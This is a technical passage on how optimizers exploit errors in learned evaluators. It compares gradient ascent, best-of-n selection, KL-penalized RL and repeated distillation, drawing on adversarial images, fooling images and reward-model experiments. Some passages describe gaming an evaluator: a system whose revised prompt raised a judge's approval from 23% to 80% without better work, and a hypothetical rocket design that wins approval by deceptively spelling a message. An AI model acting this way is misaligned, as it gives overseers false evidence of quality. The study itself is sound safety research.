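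The linear explanation is not literally correct. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along straight lines through the input space. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the line along the gradient's signs crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same piece. But the gradient's advantage only requires the slopes to stay roughly similar for the length of the step, and a path can cross many pieces whose slopes differ only a little.

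Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) reported measurements in *Robustness of classifiers* that support this weaker version. They also proved that if the boundary between two classes does not curve too sharply, the random change needed to alter a label is about √d times as large as the smallest change that would do so. For the ImageNet photographs they used, √d is about 400. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of random noise.

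Fawzi and colleagues also studied attackers who can change an input only within a randomly chosen subspace. If the subspace has m dimensions and the full input space has d, the smallest change that fools the network is about √(d/m) times as large as it would be without the restriction. They tested this formula on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images each and subspaces that ranged from a quarter of the dimensions down to a hundredth. The average results came within 10% of the prediction. Blocking most directions at random is therefore weak protection, because an optimizer limited to 1% of them needs a change only ten times larger, which may still be invisible in a detailed photograph.

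### Images that only a network recognizes

An adversarial example starts from a real image and stays close to it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped that restriction. They started from the average of the training images plus a little noise and followed AlexNet's gradient until the network gave the chosen class a probability of 99.99%. People could not recognize most of the resulting images. Adding a penalty on large pixel values made the images more recognizable and slightly lowered the network's confidence.

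Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns to tell classes apart by estimating the probability of a label given an image, but doesn't learn how probable the image itself is. The region of input space that it assigns to "starfish" can therefore be vastly larger than the region that photographs of starfish occupy. Reward models that learn from comparisons also don't learn how probable their inputs are.

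Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure such regions. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with each image made up of 3,072 numbers. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident of a class, and repeated this many times. Then they estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary network it was about 3,060 of the 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. They found a similar gap in CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. CLIP's region for a string of gibberish had as many dimensions as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

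Part of the 3,060 is due to the method, because each run stops soon after it crosses the 90% line and so keeps much of its starting noise. The main conclusion still holds, because this means that almost any random image has a nearby image that the network confidently classifies as a cat. Gradient ascent can therefore reach a near-perfect score without going anywhere near a real cat.

### Robustness in 2026

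These early networks had no defenses. The main defense since then has been adversarial training, which uses the network's own gradient to alter images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained this way from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each model against a standard set of four attacks.

| Test | Largest change per pixel value | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack |
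|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Defenses have made real progress. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classifies 94.8% of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack. Small changes still defeat the best defended CIFAR-10 model on only about a quarter of images, though the defense lowers accuracy on unaltered ones. The accuracy figures under attack are also upper limits, because a stronger attack might succeed where the four used here fail. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024.

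Models that connect images with language are further behind on robustness. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), an adversarially trained version of CLIP averaged 55.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 38.4% under attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 1/255. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) calls keeping such models both robust and accurate a critical open problem. *Dithering Defense* (2026) compared vision models with 21 million to 300 million parameters and found that size alone did not improve robustness.

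All these tests limit the optimizer to small changes around a real image. An optimizer that only maximizes a score has no such limit, so a robust accuracy of 75% is little help in predicting where it will end up. Salvatore and colleagues also ran their unrestricted ascent on robust CIFAR-10 networks. Starting from noise, it had to travel much further than on an ordinary network, in some cases about the distance between two random images. The regions shrank to roughly 250 dimensions for the most robust networks, still far more than the 10 or so of real photographs. Most of the final images still looked like noise, except in a few classes with the smallest regions. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer. Adversarial training therefore brings the evaluator's gradients closer to human judgment, but not close enough for people to trust the result of a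 long optimization.

### Many rounds of selection without a gradient

The figure of 10^64 random steps applies to a single round of selection, as in best-of-n, where no draw depends on an earlier draw's score. Suppose instead that an optimizer draws 1,000 random steps, takes the best one, and repeats this from the new position until it has done ten rounds. Each round gains 0.102, so the 10,000 draws raise the score by 1.02, slightly more than the gradient step does. Using all 10,000 draws in one round would gain 0.12. The ten steps are mostly perpendicular to the gradient, so the candidate ends up 3.3 from its starting point instead of 1. But even with random steps of length 3.3, a single round would need about 10^23 draws to gain as much.

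Selection also wastes most of the information in the scores, since it uses them only to pick the best step. An optimizer could instead multiply each of the 1,000 random steps by the gain it produced, which reverses the steps that lowered the score, and add up the results. The sum has a component of about 1 along w, because the squared gains average 1/1,000 each, and a sideways component of about the same size. Rescaled to length 1, the sum gives a step that gains about 0.71, seven times as much as the best of the 1,000 steps. The score-only policy gradient uses the same idea.

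Repeating best-of-n also removes its main safeguard, the factor-n bound. Each later round draws from a new distribution around the previous winner, so the bound holds only relative to that distribution. After many rounds, the candidate can be one that the base distribution would never produce.

Nguyen and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They made most of their fooling images by evolution, without gradients. Their program stored the highest-scoring image so far for each class, changed one of the stored images at random, and replaced a class's image whenever the new one scored higher for that class. On handwritten digits, the classifier's median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, and the images looked nothing like digits.

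On ImageNet, results depended on what the program mutated. When it changed individual pixel values, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes reached at least 99%. Following the gradient worked well even on individual pixels. When the program instead mutated small networks that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, probably because one change to a pattern alters many pixels together, which leaves fewer directions to search.

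The comparison suggests that using the gradient greatly reduces the computation needed to find errors, especially in many dimensions, but that a long run of adaptive steps can find them without the gradient. Nguyen and colleagues did not match the computing budgets, so their results don't show how much computation the gradient saves.

Retraining on the evolved images gave uneven protection. On digits, evolution still found new fooling images after fifteen rounds of adding earlier ones to the training data under a separate "fooling" label. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had partly learned to recognize the style of the drawing program, and it labeled 45 of 70 pictures from the same kind of program as fooling images, although people had bred those pictures to look like real objects. Scoring images by the average of three different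 networks did not prevent fooling either, since evolution still reached at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

Hiding an evaluator's gradient is therefore a poor way to defend it. If a developer rounds every score to one decimal place, the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere and gradient ascent stops. But the errors remain, and a search that compares scores can still find them by taking steps large enough to change the rounded value.

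Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, applied a gradient-free search to four of the more robust ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they picked two classifiers, assigned them different targets, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched for an image that would make each highly confident in its own target. The search adjusted 130 numbers that control a pretrained image generator. It scored 22 images per generation and shifted its sampling toward the better ones, for up to 500 generations, or 11,000 images per run. The generator kept the results object-like, and people mostly agreed about what they showed. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice between the two classes 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

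Each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images aimed at it. The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers being compared always disagreed and a person's choice could match only one of them. One classifier could still have done much better than the others, but none did. Reznik and colleagues calculated by simulation that a classifier with humanlike category boundaries would have matched people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. An adaptive search therefore found confident errors in all four classifiers using only their scores, while staying among images that people could classify.

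Some of these errors were specific to the targeted classifiers. Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers the search had not targeted did better on the same images. Seventeen other classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A second evaluator that the optimizer never used would therefore catch some of the errors that the search exploits, but it would make many of the same errors itself.

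## Comparing the two methods at the same score

A method can look more prone to error just because it reached a higher score. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, sampled candidates with a score of 3 had an expected true value of 1.0, and those with a score of 10 had an expected true value of 0.4. Suppose gradient ascent reaches a score of 10 and best-of-n reaches 3. Gradient ascent's candidates would be worse on average even if both methods returned the same mix of good and bad candidates at every score, and an engineer could remove the difference by stopping the ascent at 3. But if gradient ascent also adds more error than sampling does for each point of score, its candidates would still be worse at 3.

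Scott Garrabrant put this question to readers of the online forum LessWrong in *How does Gradient Descent Interact with Goodhart?* (2019). He usually pictured optimization as sampling and described taking the best of 2^n samples as "n bits of optimization", so best-of-1,024 is ten bits. Adversarial examples made him doubt that gradient methods fit this picture, and he worried most about systems that optimize against a model of human approval.

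### A test at equal scores

Garrabrant's proposed test starts with a true function V and a proxy U, which could be V plus a random function or a network trained to copy V. The experimenter draws one set of points from a base distribution. A second set comes from the same distribution but then goes through local optimization on U, for example k steps of gradient ascent. From each set the experimenter keeps only the points whose scores fall in the same narrow, high band, and compares their average true values:

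E[V(x) | y < U(x) < y + ε], for random x and for locally optimized x.

If the random points have the higher average, local optimization has done more damage than its scores alone would explain. Garrabrant also allowed local search without derivatives, which samples a few points near the current one and keeps the best. He expected the result to depend heavily on the choice of functions and optimizer, and wanted to learn which choices matter.

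For best-of-n, the result follows from a short proof. Best-of-n multiplies the base probability of each candidate by a factor g that depends only on its score, so q(x) = p(x)·g(U(x)). Among candidates with the same score y, the factor g(y) is the same for all and cancels:

q(x | U = y) = p(x | U = y).

The average true value at a given score is therefore the same for one random draw as for best-of-1,000. Winners are still subject to the winner's curse, but so is any random sample with the same score. The proof also covers the pessimistic method and quantilization, where the probability of returning a candidate also depends only on its score.

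### The experiment by Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran the test. Their true function was a neural network with ten inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden layers of ten tanh neurons each. With random weights, the network was so smooth that a proxy could easily copy it, so they first trained it on 1,023 points with random values. They then trained a proxy with the same architecture on the true function's values at only 50 points.

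They then drew a million points uniformly, recorded their scores, and took 50 gradient steps on the proxy from each point. They sorted the original and optimized points into buckets covering scores within 0.01 of a central value, compared the true values within each bucket, and averaged over ten repetitions with new networks. At the same proxy score, the gradient-optimized points had lower true values fairly consistently.

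Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen then trained a new proxy to match the true function's gradients at the sampled points instead of its values. This reversed the result, and the gradient-optimized points now had higher true values than random points with the same score.

They checked that the optimized and random points in each bucket had similar average scores, since a difference would spoil the comparison. The averages did differ in wide buckets, but by at most 0.01 at the final width. As a second check, they replaced gradient ascent with best-of-100, which matched random sampling, as the proof above requires.

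The experiment shows that the effect can go either way, but it is a poor guide to how big the effect is in large systems. It used one architecture, one length of ascent and ten inputs. The proxy had the same form as the true function V, so some setting of its weights would have matched V exactly. Nobody can assume that a reward model could match human judgment that way. The base distribution was also unlike real data. In the earlier example with 1,000 numbers, the gradient's errors came from directions in which real candidates hardly vary. That can't explain the result here, because points drawn uniformly from a cube vary equally in every direction.

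### Accurate values and accurate slopes

Two functions can have similar values but very different slopes. Suppose the score is the sum of a true value V = sin(x) and an error W = 0.2 sin(20x), with x drawn uniformly over a full period of V. V accounts for 96% of the variance in the scores, so among random points a difference of 1 in score goes with an average difference of about 0.96 in true value. But W's slope reaches 4, while V's never exceeds 1, so V accounts for only 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%, of the average gain in score on the first small gradient step.

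A large, slowly varying error has the opposite effect. With W = 2 sin(x/20) and x drawn over many waves of V, V accounts for 20% of the variance in the scores but 99% of the gain from a small gradient step, because W changes little near any one point.

This probably explains why the result reversed. A proxy trained on values at 50 points can match them closely and still slope the wrong way between them. If it is trained on slopes instead, it can get the local direction right, but small slope errors can add up to a large error in value over a long distance. A constant error would favor neither method, since it shifts every score equally.

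Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen could train on the true gradients because they had built the true function. People who design molecules or materials have only the results of past experiments. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, estimate gradients from pairs of such results. They train the proxy so that its gradient, integrated along the line from x to x′, equals the measured difference V(x′) − V(x). They build on a 2025 proof by Hoang and colleagues that the gap between the proxy's gradients and the true ones limits how much a gradient search can lose.

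The slopes along the line sum to U(x′) − U(x), so the method amounts to matching differences in score. Reward models trained on comparisons also learn from differences. In both cases, a ripple in the learned score that rises and falls between two examples leaves their difference unchanged, so training removes it only if some examples are close together. On a four-dimensional test function, Fadhel and colleagues found that errors in the slopes grew considerably as they cut the training set from 8,000 examples. Their remedy is to generate artificial functions that resemble the data, train the proxy on uphill paths across them, and then fine-tune it on the real results. With small datasets, this approach found better designs than competing methods.

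Best-of-n uses only the evaluator's ranking of outputs, so it does not need accurate slopes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can be worse than a less accurate one for policy-gradient training. Such training also depends on how much the scores of the policy's own outputs differ, which the ranking does not determine.

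### Two directions with different natural variation

The two methods still differ in the next example, which has no ripples because its slopes are constant. Each candidate consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers, a and b, with means of 0 and variances of 1 and 0.01, respectively. The true value is V = a, and the evaluator's score is U = a + 3b.

Among base samples, the score has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.01 = 1.09, of which a contributes 1, so 1/1.09, or 92%, of the score gained by selection is true value. A step along the score's gradient, (1, 3), raises the score by 1 through a for every 9 through b, so only 10% of its gain is true value.

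Suppose each method raises the score from 0 to 3. Selection needs about 300 draws, and its average winner has a = 2.75 and b = 0.08. Gradient ascent from the average candidate ends at a = 0.3 and b = 0.9. This puts b nine standard deviations from its mean, although the endpoint is only 0.95 from the average candidate in Euclidean distance, compared with 2.75 for selection's average winner. Gradient ascent takes the shortest path to a score of 3, while selection finds the kind of candidate that the base distribution most often produces at that score. The base density at the gradient's endpoint is about 10^−16 times the density at selection's average winner.

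Garrabrant's test would compare candidates that start at random and then climb. If every candidate climbs by 2 points, those that end at 3 began at 1, with an expected true value of 0.92. The climb adds 0.2, for a total of 1.12. Random candidates that score 3 without climbing have an expected true value of 2.75.

The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. Let base candidates have mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. Let U = u·x and V = v·x. The covariance between a candidate and its score is E[x(u·x)] = Σu, and the variance of the score is uᵀΣu. For normal distributions, the average candidate with score s is therefore

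E[x | U = s] = s·Σu / (uᵀΣu).

Gradient ascent from the average candidate instead reaches s·u / (uᵀu). Selection moves along Σu and the gradient along u. Multiplying by Σ shrinks the movement in directions where base candidates hardly vary, and a plain gradient step leaves that factor out. The shares of the gain that are true value are

selection: vᵀΣu / (uᵀΣu)  gradient: vᵀu / (uᵀu).

If all directions vary equally and independently, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so it cancels and the shares are the same for both methods. The table changes only the variance of b in the example.

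| Variance of b | True share of selection's gain | True share of the gradient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 3% | 10% |

In the last row, selection does worse than the gradient because base samples vary most in the direction that the evaluator wrongly rewards. Training makes this less likely. A wrong slope in a direction with a lot of variation causes large errors on the training data, so training corrects it. In ordinary linear regression on noisy labels, the typical error in a slope is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the input. With the variances of the original example, the typical error in the slope for b would be ten times that for a. Weight decay and other methods that keep weights small reduce the slopes that the data barely constrain, which makes the gradient safer.

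### Penalties that restore the direction of selection

If training subtracts β times the KL divergence from the expected score, the distribution that maximizes the result is

π(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(U(x)/β),

which statisticians call an exponential tilting of the base distribution. For normally distributed candidates, the exponent is −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x + u·x/β. Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same covariance and a mean of Σu/β. The penalty brings Σ back. In the two-direction example, β = 0.36 moves the average to a = 2.75 and b = 0.08, the same point that selection reaches at a score of 3.

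This agreement does not depend on normal distributions. Exponential tilting reweights candidates by their score alone, so by the earlier proof it returns the same mix of candidates as best-of-n at any given score. An actual training run may not produce the exponentially tilted distribution. Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO on their summarization reward model and found that labelers rated the two methods' summaries about the same when their average reward was equal, but PPO had moved further from the base model in KL divergence. Since exponential tilting reaches any average reward with the smallest possible divergence, PPO must have made some changes that were not needed to reach its reward.

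Gradient ascent on the input can include a similar penalty. If the optimizer climbs U(x) + β log p(x), the slope is u − βΣ⁻¹x, which is zero at x = Σu/β. The penalty corrects the endpoint but not the whole path, because ascent from the average candidate starts along u, and b reaches its final value long before a does. If the ascent in the example stops when the score has risen by 0.34, only 29% of the gain is true value.

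A penalty on the squared distance from the starting point does not help in this way. It treats a change of 0.1 in b the same as a change of 0.1 in a, although 0.1 is a full standard deviation for b and a tenth of one for a. The optimizer still moves along u, but less far.

Measuring b in standard deviations does help. The score becomes a + 0.3b′, its gradient is (1, 0.3), and 92% of the score gained by a step along the gradient is true value. A generator can do this rescaling automatically. Suppose it turns independent standard normal numbers z into candidates x = Gz, so that Σ = GGᵀ. The score's gradient with respect to z is Gᵀu, and a step along it moves the candidate by GGᵀu = Σu. Real generators are not linear, so this holds only for small steps. A long ascent can still push z to values that the generator would almost never receive.

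### When the gradient does better

Several people who answered Garrabrant argued that gradient ascent might exploit errors less than sampling does. One compared local search to water flowing downhill across the United States. Far more water reaches the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, even though Death Valley is lower, because the Mississippi drains a much larger area. Random sampling would land on equal areas of the two places equally often.

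The answer applied this to a program that designs rockets for human approval. Many almost-working designs surround each working rocket, so local search can reach it by many routes. A rocket whose shape wins approval by spelling out a message to the experimenter is more fragile, because small changes spoil the message.

Whether this argument holds depends on the size of a solution's high-scoring region and the size of its basin, the set of starting points from which gradient ascent reaches it. Suppose that working designs and deceptive ones each fill a millionth of the space at the required score. Random sampling then returns them equally often. If gradient ascent leads to working designs from 10% of starting points and to deceptive ones from 0.1%, it returns 100 working designs for every deceptive one. In general, gradient ascent has the advantage when the ratio of basin size to high-scoring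 region size is larger for working designs than for deceptive ones.

In the same thread, John Maxwell described the unfavorable case, in which errors form narrow spikes with broad bases. Sampling rarely hits these spikes, but gradient ascent climbs them from far away. Image classifiers without special defenses look more like this case, since Salvatore and colleagues could reach a confident error from almost any random noise. The basin argument is more plausible when ascent starts from reasonable designs and an error requires many details to fit together.

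Maxwell's other argument concerned the slopes. Since ∇U = ∇V + ∇W, the covariance of the proxy's slope with the true slope is

cov(∇U, ∇V) = var(∇V) + cov(∇W, ∇V).

If the slopes of V and W are uncorrelated, the last term is zero and the covariance is positive, so following the proxy raises the true value on average. But this only compares the optimized candidate with its starting point. In the two-direction example, gradient optimization raises the true value by a tenth of the gain in score, yet does much worse than selection at the same score.

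Maxwell therefore suggested comparing the highest-scoring candidates from each method instead of those in a band. Gradient ascent can do better in that comparison. In the example, it reaches a true value of 3 at a score of 30, while selection reaches 2.75 at a score of 3. But the ascent moves b by 90 standard deviations, so the result depends on the evaluator's slopes staying the same far outside the data. Maxwell assumed that the noise is roughly the same size everywhere, and pointed out that a trained model's errors are likely to grow away from its training data. Heavy-tailed errors, as in the earlier example, would also invalidate the argument.

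Another participant objected to using random functions as a setting. If someone knows nothing about how the error relates to the candidates, the candidate with the highest score is also the best guess for the one with the highest true value. Goodhart's law usually causes trouble because the proxy leaves out something that competes with it, as in the story of Soviet factories that met a quota for the number of nails by making tiny, useless ones. Manheim (2019) had tried simulations with random polynomials and agreed that random functions were a poor place to start. Random points in a cube are far from optimal, so a change that raises the proxy need not sacrifice anything else. An answer from a well-trained language model is already fairly good in many ways, which makes such trade-offs more likely.

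### The same test on network weights

One answer in the thread noted that training a neural network also optimizes a proxy. The candidate is a setting of the network's weights, the proxy score is accuracy on the training examples, and the true value is accuracy on new examples. Researchers can fix the score at 100% and compare gradient training with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly.

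*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) used guess and check to argue that networks do not need gradient descent to generalize well. *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler?* had found that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, tends to find the same functions as random sampling of weights. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) traced the 2023 result to unusual starting weights, which made SGD stop improving too early. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 small networks from each method that all classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 perfectly. With the unusual starting weights, accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

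Guess and check takes too long with more than a few dozen examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, instead used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, in networks whose weights are each +1 or −1. With 30 training examples of handwritten digits in ten classes, a typical network that classified them all correctly had a test accuracy of 28.5%, compared with 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 examples, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Across their three architectures and two datasets, the gap generally shrank with more data but never closed.

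Here the gradient does better at an equal score, the opposite of what happened with Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's first proxy. The size of the advantage depends on the network's width and depth. Peleg and Hein found that widening the network improved SGD but left guess and check mostly unchanged, while deepening it hurt both. For a simplified model, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess and check becomes worse than gradient descent as width grows, but that guess and check improves with depth. These results concern weights scored on correctly labeled examples, so they are weak evidence about images or answers scored by a flawed network. They do show that a gradient doesn't always find worse solutions than random sampling at the same score.

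Networks with the same training accuracy can still differ in loss, which is what SGD minimizes. The loss keeps falling after every training example is classified correctly, as the network becomes more confident. Peleg and Hein found that fully trained networks had much lower losses than random ones, even after adjusting for the scale of the weights, so the two groups could hardly be compared at equal loss. They therefore also looked at networks after a single pass through the training data, when the losses did overlap, and SGD still had the higher test accuracy at equal loss.

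The same difficulty arises with learned evaluators that have many inputs. Garrabrant's test can compare the two methods only at scores that random sampling reaches, and gradient ascent soon exceeds those scores.

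## Reinforcement learning and best-of-n against reward models of language

Reinforcement learning methods such as PPO take many small steps, as gradient ascent does, but like best-of-n, they use only the evaluator's scores on samples. In theory, the ideal result of this training is close to what best-of-n returns. Actual training can deviate from that ideal, so comparing the two methods requires experiments.

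### A gradient without the evaluator's slope

A policy's expected score is the sum of π(x)U(x) over all possible answers x. Training changes the policy's weights θ and therefore the probabilities π(x), but the score of any given answer stays the same. The derivative therefore falls only on π:

∇_θ Σ π(x)U(x) = Σ U(x) ∇_θ π(x) = Σ π(x) · U(x) ∇_θ log π(x).

The last step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π to turn the sum into an average over answers sampled from the policy, which can be estimated from a batch. Unlike the pathwise derivative, the result doesn't contain the slope of U with respect to the answer.

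Suppose a policy chooses among three answers, each with an adjustable number called a logit. Exponentiating and rescaling the logits gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The answers score 0, 1 and 3, for an average of 0.6. The derivative of that average with respect to each logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average, so the three derivatives are −0.36, 0.12 and 0.24. The update makes the first answer less likely and the other two more likely. If the reward model would give a score of 50 to a fourth answer that the policy almost never writes, a batch of samples would almost certainly not include it, and the update would be the same. An input gradient could lead toward that answer if the score rose along the way.

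Because of these differences from the average, such training depends on the spread of the scores as well as their ranking. When the spread is small, the policy barely changes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected score by a fixed amount. The bound scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so it is ten times longer when the variance is 1,000 times smaller. It also applies to the time needed to raise the expected true value, so low variance slows both improvement and overoptimization. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with widely spread scores sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

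### The ideal result of training with a KL penalty

Exponential tilting maximizes the expected score minus β times the KL divergence. To prove this, write the tilted distribution as π*(x) = p(x) exp(U(x)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and solve for the score, which gives U(x) = β log(π*(x)/p(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖p) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

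The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximum.

The same identity limits how far another good method can be from π*. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that if a policy moves no further from the base distribution than π* does, and its average score falls short of π*'s by ε, then its KL divergence from π* is at most ε/β. For example, with normally distributed scores, best-of-100 moves 3.6 nats from the base distribution and reaches an average score of 2.51 standard deviations, while tilting reaches 2.69 at the same divergence. Here β = 0.37, so the divergence of best-of-100 from the tilted distribution is only 0.49 nats.

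### Why best-of-n comes close

Both methods multiply each answer's base probability by a factor that grows with its score. If u is the fraction of base samples that an answer outscores, the factor is n·u^(n−1) for best-of-n and exp(U/β)/Z for tilting. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that, for a given KL divergence, the factor exp(c·u) gives the highest win rate against the base model by the evaluator's ranking. This factor tilts by percentile instead of raw score, and the divergence determines c. Best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.19 nats and wins 66.7% of the time, while the best possible policy at that divergence wins 67.6%. The gap shrinks as n increases beyond 2.

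Best-of-n is also the exact optimum of penalized training on a different reward. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the score with log u, where u is the answer's percentile as a fraction, and sets β to 1/(n − 1). The tilting factor exp(U/β) then becomes u^(n−1), which is best-of-n's factor before rescaling. Log u is −4.6 at the 1st percentile, −0.7 at the median and 0 for the best possible answer, so most of the reward comes from avoiding bad answers. Sessa and colleagues suspect that this makes the log-percentile reward harder to exploit than the raw score.

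Tilting by the raw score therefore matches best-of-n exactly only if the raw score is a multiple of log u plus a constant. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves this for continuous scores on single-token outputs. Scores of this form have a fixed maximum and become exponentially rarer below it, but real reward models need not produce such scores.

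For long answers, best-of-n and tilting can become alike without this condition. Yang and colleagues assume that a language model draws each token independently and that the total score is the sum of the token scores. If n = exp(δm), where m is the answer's length and δ is the allowed divergence per token, the average scores of the two methods become equal in the limit as m grows. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and prove that the KL divergence between the methods, divided by the length, goes to zero. The methods become alike because the average score per token hardly varies between long answers under either one. Both therefore return answers with nearly the same score, and among answers with the same score they return the same mix.

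However, the required n grows exponentially with the length of the answer. At δ = 0.1, an answer of 500 tokens requires n = e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. In Yang and colleagues' numerical example, where answers are only ten tokens long and n is about 3, the token frequencies already agree closely. But we can conclude little from the theorem alone about best-of-100 on a page of text.

Tilting and best-of-n differ most on rare answers with extreme scores, because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, while tilting has no such limit. In the example with normally distributed scores, tilting at the same divergence as best-of-100 makes an answer that scores 5 about 19,000 times as likely as before, and one that scores 10 about 13 billion times as likely. If a flaw with a score of 10 occurs once in a trillion base samples, the tilted policy produces it 1.3% of the time, and best-of-100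 produces it at most once in ten billion outputs. Exact tilting would therefore be more dangerous if a reward model had such errors. A real training run may never reach such answers, because it learns only from answers that the policy samples.

### Where training departs from the ideal

Tilting adds U/β to the log-probability of each answer and subtracts a constant that is the same for all answers, so rare and common answers with the same score get the same boost. The policy gradient gives the rare answer a smaller boost, because each derivative includes the answer's own probability as a factor, as in the three-answer example. If an excellent answer has a probability of one in a million, its logit hardly moves at first. A policy with a separate logit for every answer would therefore shift probability toward the better of its common answers long before it made the rare excellent ones likely.

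A developer can train a model to reproduce its own best-of-n distribution, a process called distillation, and then repeat the process from the new model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round leaves the model only as good as best-of-n from the base model, so further gains need more rounds. Each round can multiply an answer's probability by n, so k rounds can multiply it by n^k. Sessa and colleagues use the fact that k exact rounds are the same as a single best-of-n^k. With two rounds, for example, the final answer is the best of n winners, each chosen from n draws, so it is the best of n² draws.

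Ten rounds with n = 4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,048,576, although each round draws only four samples for each answer it returns. If a flaw occurs in one base sample in a million and always gets the highest score, it ends up in 65% of outputs. PPO also has no fixed limit on how much it can multiply an answer's probability. Its usual form stops rewarding further increases once an update has raised the probability by a set proportion, such as 20%, but a hundred batches that each raised it by 20% would multiply it by 83 million.

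The n^k limit assumes that every round copies the best-of-n distribution exactly. With 10,000 prompts and four samples each, the first round has a 4% chance of producing a one-in-a-million flaw, so the model would usually have no example of it to copy. But a neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so training on one answer changes the probability of similar answers that nobody sampled.

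Repeated rounds of best-of-n selection and distillation can follow a general trend in an evaluator's scores far beyond the base model's samples, even without the evaluator's gradient. Suppose that base answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and that the evaluator always scores the longer answer higher. Best-of-4 then returns answers that average 251 words. If distillation raises the model's average by about 51 words each round but leaves the spread at 50, the second round reaches 303 words and the tenth reaches 715, more than ten standard deviations above the base average. Ten rounds of exact selection, equivalent to best-of-1,048,576 from the base model, would reach only about 444 words because exact selection narrows the spread each time.

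Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a language model normally gives every finite string a probability above zero. Training therefore turns answers that were already possible, but would never have appeared in a realistic number of base samples, into common ones. Wahi also distinguishes a single round of selection from repeated adaptation to a fixed evaluator, which can happen without changing the weights. In one case, a revised prompt raised a judge model's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

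Distilling best-of-n into a model changes the result when the copying is imperfect. Gui and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt from a model with 2.8 billion parameters and trained it to imitate best-of-8. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winners improved it only marginally. They also trained it to raise the probability of each winner relative to the worst of the eight answers. The model could meet this objective by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst answer's probability fell further. The lost probability tended to go to very long answers.

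Combining the two objectives gave a high win rate with little change in length. Other preference-training methods reached similar win rates but nearly doubled the average length, and the measured KL divergence did not reflect these changes well. The same reward model ranked the training answers and served as the ground truth in the tests, so its scores had no error by the experiment's own standard. The differences in length at similar win rates therefore came from the training methods.

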